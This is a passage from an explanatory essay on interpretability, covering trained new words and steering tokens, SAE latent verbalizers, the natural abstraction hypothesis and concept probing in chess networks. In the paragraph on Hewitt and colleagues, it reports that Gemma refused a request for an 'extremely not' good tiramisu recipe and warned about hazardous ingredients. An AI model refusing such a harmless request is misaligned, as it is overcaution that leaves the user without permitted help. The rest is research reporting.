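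But a concept of brevity takes more than a disposition to give short answers. The training only had to find some input that produced the right answers. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) compared ways of training new words in a pilot study on two small Qwen models. They tested whether a model could recognise the word's property in new answers, and whether it could say which of two answers had more of it, regardless of their order. Words trained only by requests for "a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training objective. Words trained on questions about the property, such as whether an answer contained it, almost always passed, which isn't surprising because the test used the same kinds of questions. The failures suggest that a word can control a model's behaviour without working as a name for it.

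The position of an embedding gives another clue. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trained tokens for behaviours such as answering in French. The token for that behaviour ended up close to the existing word "French", its nearest neighbour, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. A token trained to combine two behaviours was not close to any existing word, even "and", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of only about 0.1. The model may still have been able to combine instructions before training added this new embedding.

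Most of these words stand for properties that people can already name. One exception described answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. Gemma can't look up Gemini's probabilities, so the word probably stands for some style that tends to go with high ones. "Made" therefore seems to describe this concept better than "found".

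The position paper has a better candidate for a found concept. Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model rate its own answers out of 5, then trained a new word for "good" to favour the highest-rated answers over the lowest. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good responses, the answers averaged 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. Asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The team had not trained the word with "not", but the refusal fitted Gemma's ratings, since refusals were often the answers it rated lowest. The new word had captured a standard the model already had, which differs from most people's idea of a bad recipe.

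### A model trained to describe directions

A researcher can also ask a model about a direction that has no word. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) adds an SAE latent's decoder column to a model's activations partway through a fixed prompt and trains the later layers to write the latent's label. The model is given no texts on which the latent is active. Hewitt and colleagues, by contrast, had asked an otherwise unchanged model.

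The best version was Gemma 3 27B trained on 48,000 labelled latents. Its descriptions of 1,000 latents it hadn't seen agreed with the existing labels 52.3% of the time, as scored by a language model. Agreement was 1.6% before training, and 1,500 examples raised it to 36.4%. On a second dictionary for the same layer, the trained model reached 64.4%.

Meng and colleagues warn that agreement with a label doesn't make a description correct, because the labels are themselves guesses based on texts. The trained model's description is sometimes more accurate than the label. One latent was labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the trained model described it as "forever", the word that consistently activated it most.

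This method is harder to apply to concepts that have no name. The team selected latents whose texts had a clear common pattern and whose labels fitted it, so the model had little chance to learn what to do when no phrase fits, and would probably give the nearest familiar one. Training also changes the later layers, which determine how the original model uses a direction. The description therefore comes from a modified copy, and researchers would still need to check it against the original.

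### How many nameless concepts should we expect?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that many kinds of capable learner will settle on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, an engineer can predict how hard a gas will push on a piston from its temperature and density, without knowing where each molecule is. Those few numbers summarise almost everything about the molecules that matters from a distance, so any system making such predictions with limited memory would do well to use them too. If the hypothesis is right, most of what capable networks represent should match concepts that people already have or could easily learn. Nameless concepts should be uncommon and occur mainly where a network has experience that people lack.

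AlphaZero is a better test of this hypothesis than language models, which learn from text that people wrote using human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts became readable at around the same time in training, while its knowledge of openings was developing quickly. People and AlphaZero learned the game separately and ended up with some of the same information, as the hypothesis predicts. But probe results alone don't show that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves.

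In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give contrary evidence from a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. This may be right, but, as with the Othello network, a concept can seem to be missing because researchers probed for it in the wrong form. The last layers may also drop information that is no longer needed once the network has selected a move.

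Hewitt and colleagues reject the related view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models grow. They point out that tiny, meaningless changes to a prompt can still cause large changes in a model's answer, and that no human concept explains this. They also expect the gap to widen once systems surpass people, because those systems can do things that we don't yet know how to do. The second argument is stronger, but a defender of natural abstractions can accept much of it. A superhuman system could for a while have many concepts that people have no words for, all of which people could learn, just as somebody who has never seen snow may have no word for slush but can learn it in a minute.

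It is also unclear how closely two concepts must match to count as the same. The latent labelled "emergency preparedness" was also active on a sentence about prisoners' demands, so a network's concept may include the same central examples as ours but differ on unusual cases. If that counts as a match, the hypothesis is easier to defend, but labelling the network's concept with a familiar word can still mislead people about those cases.

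We can't infer from the AlphaZero study how common unlearnable concepts are. Its first filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, so a concept that only such a network could learn might have passed. That concept would then probably have been among the five on which the grandmasters didn't improve. But a learnable concept could also have been among those five, because there were so few puzzles for each concept.
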